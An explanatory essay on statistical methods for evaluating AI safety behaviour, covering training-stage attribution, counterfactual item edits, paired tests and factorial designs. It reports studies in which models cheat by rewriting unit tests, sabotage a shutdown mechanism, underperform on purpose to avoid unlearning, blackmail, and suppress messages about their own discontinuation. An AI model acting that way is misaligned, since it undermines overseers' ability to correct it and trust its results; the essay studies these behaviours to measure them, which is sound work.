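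The reference solutions in Ge and colleagues' data affect difficulty on one benchmark but not on another. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent never sees the reference solution, so its text can't make the task harder. It helps predict difficulty because it indicates how much work the task involves. In GSO, a benchmark on making programs faster, an agent passes only if its program reaches 95 per cent of the speed of the expert's version, so a better reference solution would make the task harder. Ge and colleagues suspect that their task files cause difficulty and don't just indicate it, but they acknowledge that predictive experiments cannot distinguish the two.

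Features that nobody recorded can also distort a weight. Suppose a threat adds 0.2 to the difficulty of behaving safely, and having no safe option adds 1.5. If 80 per cent of the scenarios with threats lack a safe option, compared with 20 per cent of the others, and the evaluator has recorded only the threats, their estimated weight will be

0.2 + 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.1

The formula would predict new scenarios well as long as their writers kept the same habits. It would fail for a scenario with a threat and an easy way out. An evaluator who removed the threats to make a system safer would get less than a fifth of the improvement she expected.

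When features overlap, several explanations can predict equally well. Zhou and colleagues report that six of their 18 demands gave almost the same predictive power as the full set. They say their method allows causal explanations, such as attributing a failure to the shortfall when a model has an ability of 2 and the item demands 4. I would treat such an explanation as a hypothesis. To test it, someone has to lower only that demand and see whether the model then succeeds.

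The same caution applies to scaffolds. Teams on coding leaderboards submit their own runs and choose the model and scaffold together, and Bulut concludes that none of the estimated effects is causal. If the best engineers build scaffolds mainly for the best models, the estimates for both models and scaffolds will partly reflect the engineers' skill.

### Why released models rarely show which training choice mattered

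Features of a model's development can also predict ability. Truong and colleagues took 67 models with known training compute and assumed that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Their predictions had an AUROC of 0.82 for models and questions left out of the fit, close to the 0.84 for the data used in the fit. Compute may well cause much of the rise in ability, but developers who can afford more compute can probably also afford better data and more safety work.

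Even successive versions of one product can differ in several ways. On AIR-Bench, Truong and colleagues estimated abilities between −0.63 and 0.99 for four versions of GPT-3.5. That is a large change in safety, and we can't tell from the scores which part of the training produced it.

The problem is too few models, so adding benchmarks would not help. With 16 models and 20 recorded training choices, there are usually infinitely many sets of weights on those choices that reproduce all 16 abilities exactly. Developers also tend to adopt the same methods at about the same time, so even a larger pool may contain few models that have one method without the others.

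### Attributing behaviour to a stage of development

A developer can ask the question about a single model instead. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a training stage with potential outcomes. One outcome is the behaviour of the final model. The other is the behaviour of the model that would have resulted if the updates in that stage had not happened and all the other updates had gone ahead. The effect of the stage is the difference between them:

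effect of stage *S* = γ(final model) − γ(final model without *S*)

Here γ is any measure of behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues use the log probability of a given output. Suppose a model takes an unsafe action with probability 0.9, and would have taken it with probability 0.6 without a certain round of fine-tuning. The effect of that round is then ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.41.

Retraining a model without each stage in turn would take a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a stage's effect from a record of the original training. For every update in the stage, they take the change it made to the model's weights and use the curvature of the training loss to work out how much each later update shrinks or enlarges that change. They then multiply the resulting change by the sensitivity of the behaviour to the weights, and add up the results for all the updates in the stage.

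Suppose a model has a single weight, an update moved it by 0.10, and each of the next 100 updates shrinks the resulting difference by 1 per cent. The remaining difference is 0.10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.037. If the log-probability of the behaviour rises by 5 for each unit of the weight, the update's estimated effect is 5 × 0.037, or 0.18.

The method treats all these relationships as straight lines, which works only while the real and the imagined training runs stay close together. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is at most

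(*L*·*D*²/2) · e^(2ηΛ(*K* − *t*))

where *D* is the total size of the changes made in the stage, η is the highest learning rate, Λ measures how unstable the training is, and *K* − *t* is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. The constant *L* depends on the loss and on the behaviour. Doubling the changes makes the limit four times as large, and the limit grows exponentially with the number of updates. A short fine-tuning stage near the end is therefore the best case, and pretraining is the worst.

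To check the estimates, Zhang and colleagues retrained small models with one stage left out and compared the estimated and actual effects over many test examples. The correlations for the three stages were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for a Gemma 3 language model they had fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, and 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 for a model that classified photographs of faces. The estimates were least accurate for the earliest stage in both models. A high correlation means the method identifies which examples a stage affected most, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimated effects are the right size.

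The estimates were also useful for choosing which parts of training to change. In the comment data, mentions of race, gender or religion tend to occur with toxicity, and a classifier can learn to rely on them. Zhang and colleagues divided the training into ten stages and estimated how much each one had strengthened this association. The association weakened when they retrained without the three stages estimated to have strengthened it most, and it grew stronger when they left out the two estimated to have weakened it.

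The method is less informative when the cause is spread out. In another experiment, the researchers planted poisoned examples in the training data of an image classifier. The estimates identified the poisoned batches less clearly when the examples were spread evenly across all the poisoned batches than when they were concentrated in a few. If a model learned its reaction to threats from stories scattered through its pretraining data, no single stage or batch might stand out.

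For now, few evaluators could use the method on a frontier model, because it requires the gradients and optimiser state from the original training, which outsiders don't have. The formulas also assume a simpler optimiser than the ones developers commonly use for large language models, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the approach will work at that scale.

### What checkpoint comparisons add

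A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The checkpoints before and after a training stage share the same architecture and all earlier training, so if their unsafe rates on the same items differ by more than sampling noise, the difference must come from that stage. Outsiders can make this comparison when a developer publishes its checkpoints, as Ai2 has for OLMo 3, which researchers have used to study evaluation awareness.

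The comparison shows what the stage did at the time, which may differ from its effect on the final model. Suppose a model's unsafe rate is 30 per cent after instruction training, 10 per cent after safety training and 40 per cent after a last stage of training on agent tasks. Comparing the checkpoints before and after safety training shows a drop of 20 points. If the developer retrained without the safety stage and the final rate was 45 per cent, safety training would have lowered the final rate by only 5 points, because the last stage removed most of its effect. Zhang and colleagues' definition refers to the 5 points, which can be found only by retraining or with an estimate like theirs.

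A training stage also changes several things at once. Training on agent tasks, for example, introduces new data, a new reward and often longer conversations, so comparing checkpoints from before and after the stage measures only their combined effect. To separate the effects, the developer can start several short training runs from the same checkpoint and change one of these things in each.

For model D, the most useful comparison would run items 3 and 4 on every checkpoint. If the threat raised the unsafe rate from 40 to 50 per cent before the agent training and from 40 to 90 per cent after it, the threat's effect grew from 10 points to 50 during that stage. Running item 4 alone would show the same 40-point rise, but not whether the model reacted more strongly to the threat or behaved less safely in general.

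## Changing one feature of an item at a time

A feature weight can show that scenarios with threats tend to be harder, but something else in those scenarios may be the reason. To find out, an evaluator can run the model on both the original item and a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of the item and leaves the rest the same. Item 4 in the fictional matrix is a counterfactual edit of item 3.

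### From training data to measurement

Researchers first collected edited pairs on a large scale to train language models. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, changing no more than necessary. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3 per cent of original reviews correctly, but only 55.7 per cent of the revised ones, where guessing would score 50. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the revised reviews relied partly on irrelevant words, such as those naming the film's genre. Training on both sets raised the network's accuracy to 81.7 per cent on the originals and 92.0 per cent on the revisions.

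Later results from training on edited data were mixed. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited sentence pairs helped no more than the same amount of ordinary data. Joshi and He suggest in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) that this is because a model trained on edited pairs can learn to attend only to the features the editors changed. Models they trained on edits that inserted words scored 55 per cent on edits that changed a negation, while models trained on ordinary data scored 69 per cent.

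Incomplete coverage does less harm in measurement. An evaluator who edits only the threat learns nothing about other features, but her result for the threat is still valid. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses edits to measure models. Experts made small changes to items from ten existing tests, usually changing the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right. On a test of statements about pairs of photographs, a leading model got 76.4 per cent of the original items right and 61.1 per cent of the edited ones, but was consistent on only 30.1 per cent of the sets.

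The edited items might have been harder, so Gardner and colleagues also tested people on four of the ten datasets. Human scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points and the models' scores by 4.6 to 15.2, so greater difficulty explains at most part of the models' decline. The researchers also kept the contrast sets out of the models' training data. Safety evaluators need to do the same, because a model trained on pairs of items, one with a threat and one without, may learn to recognise those pairs.

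### Running a paired test

The evaluator first names the feature and the behaviour she will count. She describes the feature precisely enough for an editor to know what to add, for example "an email saying that the company will replace this AI tomorrow" rather than "a threat". She then edits only that feature, has someone check the edit, and runs both versions many times on the target and on every model in the reference pool. She keeps the settings and the judge the same throughout and compares the two versions within each pair.

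Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated much of this procedure. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function could return. After an AI agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone, only one of 30 responses contained the error. The original names had apparently caused it. A second AI model scored all the responses with one yes-or-no question, which the researchers' system had fixed before the first edit so that nobody could redefine the error after seeing which edits worked.

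Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a predictor could use the model's internal activations to predict the result without running the experiment. They gave the predictor the transcript and a description of the edit, with or without one of three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved the predictions.

Running each version only once, at temperature zero, is not a good shortcut either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can change the average score and make differences between items larger. If each fictional model made a single choice and always took its more likely option, the threat would appear to move D from never behaving unsafely to always doing so, and to have no effect on A or C. The actual effects are 50 points for D and 10 each for A and C.

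### What one pair shows about D

The threat affects D by 40 points more than it affects A, B and C on average, and this difference is D's specific sensitivity to the threat. The threat multiplies D's odds of unsafe behaviour by 13.5, which is six to nine times the factor for the other models.

These rates are exact only by assumption. For a model with unsafe rates of *p*₀ without the threat and *p*₁ with it, and *R* runs of each version, chance gives the measured effect a variance of

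[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / *R*

With 30 runs, this variance is 0.011 for D and 0.0044 for the average of the other three. The square root of their sum is a standard error of 12 points, so the 95 per cent interval for D's extra 40 points is about 16 to 64. With 100 runs, it would be 27 to 53.

Either interval is enough to reject the idea that A, B and C would have reacted as D did. The result is weaker evidence of why D reacted that way. D might be trying to avoid replacement, or it might read the email as a sign that the matter is urgent or that the scenario is a test, and each explanation predicts the same 50-point difference. The result also comes from one scenario, and more runs of the same pair can't show whether D reacts to threats in other scenarios.

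### Estimating an effect over many pairs

For that, the evaluator needs to add the threat to a range of scenarios. If *d*ᵢ is the change in the unsafe rate in pair *i*, the estimated effect is the average change *d̄* over all *n* pairs, and its standard error is

SE = √[Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*n* − 1)] / √*n*

Miller gives this formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it applies equally to two versions of the same scenarios. Anything that raises the unsafe rate by the same amount in both versions cancels out.

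The gain in precision can be large. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The smallest difference an analyst can detect without pairing is about 11 percentage points. Pairing the answers by problem lowers this to 8, and also averaging each model's answers over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

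To estimate D's specific sensitivity, the evaluator subtracts the pool's average change from D's change in each pair and applies the same formula to these excesses. Suppose that the excesses in eight scenarios are 40, 25, 60, 10, 35, 50, 0 and 20 points. Their average is 30, the standard deviation is 20 and the standard error is 7, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 13 to 47. If chance contributes about 12 points to the standard deviation, as it did with 30 runs of items 3 and 4, the true excess still varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of about √(20² − 12²) = 16. D reacts more strongly than the pool on average, but how much more depends a good deal on the scenario.

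The formula assumes that the eight pairs are independent, but they would not be if five of them were rewordings of one scenario. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how language models respond when people disclose mental health problems, used five rephrasings of each questionnaire item. It averaged the results within each of 42 symptoms and ran its paired tests on the 42 averages.

An evaluator can also go wrong by singling out D only after seeing that it reacted most, because with enough models, one will stand out by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to any number of models, so she can first test whether the models differ at all. She can also write new scenarios after choosing D and estimate D's excess from those alone.

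### Telling memory from skill

Some edits should make no difference to a competent model, and these can reveal memorised answers. In a templated benchmark, each item is a pattern with blanks, such as an arithmetic problem in which a program fills in new names and numbers. Suppose a model solves the published version of a problem 95 per cent of the time and fresh versions 70 per cent of the time. The 25-point gap suggests that the model saw the published version in training, but the new numbers might also be harder. A reference model trained before the problem was published can help separate these explanations. If its success rate falls by 10 points on the same fresh versions, memorisation could explain only the other 15 points of the gap.

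Karvonen and colleagues found a related habit in real data. When a user asked a model to convert code to MATLAB, the model replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB requests, but never when the researchers asked for R or JavaScript. A model that could not convert code at all would probably have failed in those languages too, so a habit tied to MATLAB is the more likely cause.

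### Tests that an honest solution can't pass

An edit can also change what a pass means. In an ordinary coding benchmark, an agent passes if its program satisfies a set of unit tests, which check the program's output for given inputs. A pass could come from a correct program or from a trick, such as rewriting the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) edited the unit tests to contradict the written specification. They either changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, or added a test that contradicted an existing one. The researchers told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one, so any pass counted as cheating.

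With one expected answer changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, but on 2.9 per cent of the 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are self-contained programming problems. The kind of task may not be the only reason for the difference, because the agents had more tools on SWE-bench.

When the SWE-bench tests contradicted one another, GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 on 49 per cent. GPT-4.1 rarely cheated, with only 13 cheating runs across two scaffolds, so the tasks did not force models to cheat.

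GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 had cheated at similar rates. In a further edit, the researchers told the agents that they could end a faulty task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The lack of this option seems to explain most of the cheating by the two OpenAI models, but not most of Claude Opus 4.1's.

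Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 per cent on LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests by making the instructions stricter. The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but it could not do both. An agent that passed the tests disobeyed one instruction while following another, so "cheating" describes its behaviour less convincingly than it does under the strict instructions.

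### Separating caution from attention to risk

A model that refuses every request would score well on a test containing only dangerous ones, so *DailySafe* (2026) also tests models on safe versions of dangerous conversations. In 60 conversations, it changes one earlier user message to make the user's plan either risky or safe, and keeps the final request the same. In one pair, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. Four models answered each version three times.

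| Model | Goes along with the risky plan | Goes along with the safe plan | Difference in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% | 67.8 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 70.0 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% | 64.4 | 34 |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% | 72.2 | 39 |

GPT-6 Sol looks much less safe than Claude Opus 5.5 on the risky plans alone. It also goes along with the safe plans more often, and removing the risk changes the two models' rates by nearly the same number of points. Part of the gap between them therefore comes from a general difference in caution. The 17.2 per cent is still what matters to a user about to drive into the garage.

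Measured by odds, Claude Opus 5.5 is the most sensitive to the risk, but it went along with a risky plan in only six of 180 trials, and six more would have halved its figure of 80. Claude Opus 5.5 also classified every model's replies, including its own. If it was equally lenient towards its own replies in both versions, much of the bias would cancel out of the difference in points, but not if it was more lenient when the plan was risky.

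### When an edit changes more than one thing

The email that threatens D also adds length, and it may make the scenario less believable or suggest that the company treats its AI systems badly. Any of these changes could account for part of the 50 points.

The cleanest edits replace part of an item instead of adding to it. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) pairs a photograph of a railing at a cliff edge with the questions "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" The questions differ by one word, and the paper's most detailed analyses use only pairs of equal length. In an agent scenario, however, an evaluator can rarely add a threat by changing one word.

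She can instead add a neutral edit as a control. Suppose she writes a third version of item 3, with an email of the same length in the same place about the company replacing its accounting software. If the neutral email raises D's unsafe rate from 40 to 50 per cent and the others' rates by an average of 5 points, part of the original effect came from adding any email at all. Compared with the neutral version, the threat adds 40 points for D and 5 for the pool, so D's specific sensitivity is 35 points instead of 40.

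Even edits of equal length may differ in how natural they sound. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) have a language model write edited versions of a text, for example by changing the gender of the person in a biography. They warn that one version may need only a small substitution while another needs a longer or clumsier rewrite. As one check, they compare the probabilities that a language model assigns to the versions. If the same kind of version gets nearly all the probability in most pairs, the edits may differ in more than the intended feature. Threats are unusual in emails, so a lower probability for the version with a threat would not prove that the edit was bad, but it would be a reason to reread the pairs.

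People should review the edits before anyone runs them. Reviewers who don't know which feature the evaluator is studying can list every difference they notice between two versions, rate how realistic each version is, and say whether the AI still has a safe option. They also shouldn't know how the models responded, because an edit can look cleaner to someone who knows it had a large effect. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, a language model described each edit without seeing its result and flagged about one in ten for changing several things at once.

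Some edits can also be checked by running them. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the edited tests on the original correct solution and on the unchanged code. Both should fail an impossible test, so the researchers removed any edit that either one passed. This removed 8.8 per cent of the edits that changed a single answer and 3.4 per cent of the contradictory tests. The researchers could not check the LiveCodeBench edits this way because they had no standard solutions for those tasks.

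### Who writes the edits

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the edits for ImpossibleBench and was also tested on them. This could have affected its score in either direction, because it might recognise the kind of contradiction it tends to write, or it might have written contradictions that it tends to overlook. The checks with correct and unchanged code would not detect either problem. An evaluator could have people or a different model write half of the edits, and see whether the tested model's rank among the models depends on who wrote them.

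Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at any model's responses while writing edits, because the writer will drift towards that model's weaknesses. They consider it acceptable to try a few edits on a model beforehand to decide which features are worth studying. If an evaluator rewrote the threat until D misbehaved, for example, and then ran the final wording on A, B and C, D would probably look unusually sensitive even if all four models reacted equally to threats in general.

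### Effects confined to one wording

Two careful editors may follow the same instruction quite differently. When Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two workers, the places the two changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average. Similarly, a single email threatening an AI with replacement is only one of many ways to make that threat.

To test whether an effect depends on the wording, Karvonen and colleagues described each edit by its purpose, such as removing a character from a story, and had an agent redo the edit from that description. About 90 per cent of the results replicated. An evaluator should probably expect a lower figure, because the researchers had already discarded results without a concrete explanation and kept only very large or very small effects.

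For D, the evaluator could write five versions of the threat, varying who sends it, how direct it is and where it appears. If D's unsafe rate rises by 45 to 55 points with each version, the idea of replacement is a more plausible cause than any particular phrase. If it rises by 50 points with one version and by 10 with each of the other four, the evaluator should look for what is peculiar to that one version. In this second case, the average rise of 18 points would not match the result for any version.

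Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model gets a distinction wrong but cannot confirm that the model gets it right, because nobody can write every possible edit. If none of the five threats changed D's behaviour, a sixth still might. D might also react to a threat only when its goal conflicts with its employer's, and the evaluator would have to vary both features together to discover that.

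## Varying a scenario to explain unsanctioned behaviour

Most of the public evidence that AI models will blackmail people or resist shutdown comes from scenarios that researchers built to bring out such behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 simulations (Lynch and colleagues), the model could use an email revealing an employee's affair as blackmail material. The researchers varied whether the model's goal conflicted with the goals of the people around it and whether the model faced a threat such as replacement. Conflicts and threats both made harmful actions more common. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found effects in the same direction. These results show that the behaviour depends on the situation, but people still disagree about whether it reveals a disposition or whether a scenario built to elicit it would do so in most models.

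Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, are sceptical of this research. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Trainers recorded impressive moments, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at a swan, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction with a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

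Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that people don't want, has similar faults. They say it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, is vague about what would count as scheming, and often describes models as if they had human intentions. They point out that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They compare this to a model that is instructed to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. The model may waver between the two, which nobody would consider a threat to humanity.

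The dessert example is useful because evaluators could run it. If a model ignores instructions as often over desserts as over its own shutdown, the conflict between instructions explains the behaviour and the shutdown story adds nothing to the explanation. The complaint about missing controls applies less to Lynch and colleagues, who compared versions with and without a conflict or a threat. A blackmail scenario is still good evidence that a model's safeguards can fail, even if it is weak evidence of how often they would fail in ordinary use.

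### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI agents, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

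| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that compliance takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Same instruction, and the shutdown will wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

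The 7 per cent figure exaggerates the model's resistance to shutdown, because only an immediate request for the next problem counted as compliance. A model that tried to save its work or submit its answers early failed the test, as did one that disabled the shutdown script. The last three versions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

The DeepMind team concluded that the models resisted because they didn't know whether the maths or the shutdown mattered more. If the models had a survival drive, they should have resisted when the shutdown meant deletion, and they should have kept resisting once the task was done. The result for the finished task is more convincing, because the researchers added the deletion threat only to the clearest instructions, where the models almost never resisted. If the threat doubled the odds of resistance, a rate of 0.01 per cent would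 rise only to 0.02, and the difference would almost certainly go undetected in 1,000 runs. Adding the threat to the version with 84 per cent compliance would be a better test, because the same effect would raise resistance from 16 per cent to 28.

Palisade also tried clearer instructions and found that some resistance remained. The DeepMind team ran Palisade's wordings in its own environment, where they worked less well than the team's wordings. Both groups therefore found that compliance depends heavily on the wording.

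A reader replied to the post that the instructions had only covered up the problem. The reader argued that the model still recognises that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, but for now gives more weight to explicit instructions. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with some goal. One of the researchers responded by distinguishing a model that resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task from one that learned in training to preserve itself whatever the task. The experiment fits the first explanation, and the researcher no longer counted it as evidence for the second. The reader rejected the distinction, because a more capable model could apply the same task-specific reasoning to many more tasks.

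The two sides disagree more about what the experiment implies for later models than about the experiment itself. In *All Compute Is Food*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, also attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks, not to a survival drive. An evaluator could test that explanation by varying how much of the task a shutdown would leave unfinished, for example by announcing the shutdown with one problem left or with fifty. In its fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade says that behavioural research so far has mostly shown that models can act in certain ways, and that it plans to vary prompts and environments systematically to learn when and why they do.

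Unclear instructions may also explain some cases of deliberate underperformance. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya told DeepSeek R1 that they wanted to see whether it could be deployed. R1 then read in a file that a model scoring above 50 per cent in arithmetic would undergo "unlearning" instead of deployment. It scored 50 per cent or less in about 60 per cent of runs, although it could score nearly 100. In its reasoning, R1 often assumed that the user wanted a low score. In two revised versions of the scenario, R1's rate of such low scores fell to 6.5 and 4.2 per cent, and o3's fell from 31.6 per cent to zero.

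Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about the user's intent explained the low scores. But their revisions also made the file longer and either marked the passage about consequences as for developers only or moved it into a changelog. If these changes led the model to pay less attention to the consequences, that would also have stopped it from underperforming. *Why did my model do that?*, which covers the same kind of investigation, calls such edits the most effective way to check a hypothesis but warns that it can be hard to tell what an edit changed.

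### Varying twelve features at once

A factorial design varies several features independently, so an evaluator can estimate the effect of each and see whether one changes the effect of another. Suppose an evaluator removes the goal conflict from the fictional items 3 and 4 and finds that D's unsafe rate is 10 per cent without the threat and 12 per cent with it. The threat would then add 2 points without a conflict and 50 with one, so neither feature alone would explain the 90 per cent rate.

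Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 factors with between two and eight settings each, which gives about 7.4 million combinations, so they drew the settings at random for every run. On average, runs with a threat and runs without one therefore have the same mix of other settings, and each run contributes to the estimates for all 12 factors.

The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote down their questions and main analyses in advance. They built 11 environments from six underlying scenarios. In one, an assistant that selects workplace messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the AI. In another, a spam filter could discard a report that an AI had copied itself out of the company's systems. They call such actions "unsanctioned", meaning that the model acts on its own in ways that break norms or go against what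 people intended. They avoid "misaligned" because that would imply that the model's values caused the action. GPT-5 classified each run using a description of the unsanctioned behaviour specific to that environment.

They call a factor strategic if it affects whether unsanctioned behaviour would help the model achieve a goal. The first six factors in the table are strategic and the last six are not.

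| Factor | What varied | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the prompt gives the model a goal | Large increase |
| Goal conflict | Whether people's goals differ from the model's | Large increase |
| Threat to the AI | Replacement, a milder or indirect threat, or none | Smaller, usually an increase |
| Action oversight | Whether people will review the model's actions | Small, direction varies |
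| Action efficacy | Whether the action would achieve its purpose | Small, direction varies |
| Reasoning privacy | Who can supposedly read the model's reasoning | Smaller, direction varies somewhat |
| Instruction against misalignment | From encouraging creativity to a detailed prohibition | Large decrease from prohibitions |
| Independence instruction | From acting alone to consulting people | Large, less when told to consult |
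| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task | Smaller |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task | Differs between developers |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | No consistent pattern |
| Reasoning tag | The label the model puts around its reasoning | Very small |

A few factors are missing from some environments because the researchers found no sensible way to include them. In total, they collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. They then fitted a logistic model:

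P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂))

Each *c* is the effect of the setting drawn for one factor. The intercept *b* is different for every combination of model and environment, so it absorbs both the model's general tendency toward the behaviour and the environment's tendency to bring it out. UK AISI's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, reports that a goal instruction or a goal conflict multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5, which adds 0.41 to the sum in the formula. This raises a starting rate of 4.7 per cent (an intercept of −3) to 7.0 per cent, and one of 50 per cent to 60 per cent.

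### How much the strategic factors explain

To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each improved the log-likelihood, which is higher when a fit gives more probability to what the models actually did. Let *S* be the improvement over a fit with intercepts alone from adding the strategic factors, *N* the improvement from adding the non-strategic ones, and *T* the improvement from adding all 12. The share explained by strategic factors is

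share = (*S* − *N* + *T*) / 2*T*

Suppose *S* is 60, *N* is 50 and *T* is 100. The share is then (60 − 50 + 100) / 200, or 55 per cent. The strategic factors add 60 to the fit when they enter first and 100 − 50 = 50 when they enter last, and the formula averages the two.

The researchers had enough data to estimate the share due to strategic factors for 17 of the 23 models. The share averaged slightly more than half, and for most models it was between 30 and 70 per cent. The researchers also sorted the models into four capability groups, mainly using METR's time horizons, and found no clear trend in the share across the groups.

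The even split depends on how often each setting appears, as a variance share does, so it doesn't mean that half of a model's motivation is strategic. The scenarios contained a goal conflict in 75 per cent of runs, but an instruction to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions in only 15 per cent. Including that instruction in half the runs would probably have raised the non-strategic share without any change in the models. The researchers also did not correct for the number of settings, which was 34 for the non-strategic factors and 19 for the strategic ones. They expect a correction would raise the strategic share slightly.

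The share also covers only the variation that the fit could explain. In a sample of model and environment pairs, the researchers ran the same configurations 30 times to estimate how predictable the behaviour was. Even a larger fit with details specific to each environment explained only about half of the predictable variation. The 12 factors alone often explained much less.

The label "strategic" is also difficult to justify because a model that acts on a goal instruction may simply be obeying it. One of the prompts told the model to "be wary of actions that could harm the company's interests", and that sentence could explain a refusal to send a costly email. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to rule out this alternative explanation. UK AISI's summary says the results support the view that earlier demonstrations partly reflected genuine misalignment. The paper is more cautious,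 saying that its observations do not directly show whether models are misaligned or scheming, and the paper's reading seems better supported.

The results for action efficacy also count against a purely strategic account. If a model acts to achieve an outcome, it should be less likely to act when the action wouldn't work. In some runs, for example, a person was already checking the same transcripts, so hiding a problem in them would have achieved little. Such details made little difference on average. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to the prominent parts of a story than to the consequences of their actions. They add that the models may have missed the clues about efficacy, which tended to be subtle, while goal conflicts and threats often filled several paragraphs.

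### Why a tuned scenario weakens when anyone changes it

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of these environments. They revised the environments until some appeared, sometimes after about a dozen changes. Such tuning can create false effects through circular analysis, which means using the same data to choose what to study and to draw conclusions about it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment may find that the quiet ones become more active and the active ones less so, even if the treatment did nothing, because some were quiet or active only by chance.

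The same can happen with a scenario. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 versions of a scenario with a threat and runs each version ten times. Each version has a true unsafe rate of 10 per cent, but by chance the worst will show about three unsafe runs. She keeps that version, removes the threat, runs it many more times and finds a rate of 10 per cent. The threat had no effect, but it seems to have tripled the rate because she chose the version with the most unsafe runs.

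Running the chosen version again would expose this error, but not a second one. Suppose the exact wording shifts the log-odds of the behaviour by an amount that varies between versions with a standard deviation of 1. If a typical version has a true rate of 10 per cent, the worst of 20 would have a true rate of about 42 per cent. The evaluator has found a text whose details happen to combine to produce the behaviour. Removing the threat may disturb that combination, but so might changing the company's name or moving a paragraph. A scenario tuned until it produces the behaviour will therefore tend to produce less of it after almost any change.

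Evaluators can reduce the problem by randomising settings while they tune. Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on random combinations of factors and kept revisions that raised the average rate across combinations. A wording that worked well only with a threat would raise the average less than one that worked in general. The researchers also chose the test models at random to avoid tuning an environment to one model's weaknesses.

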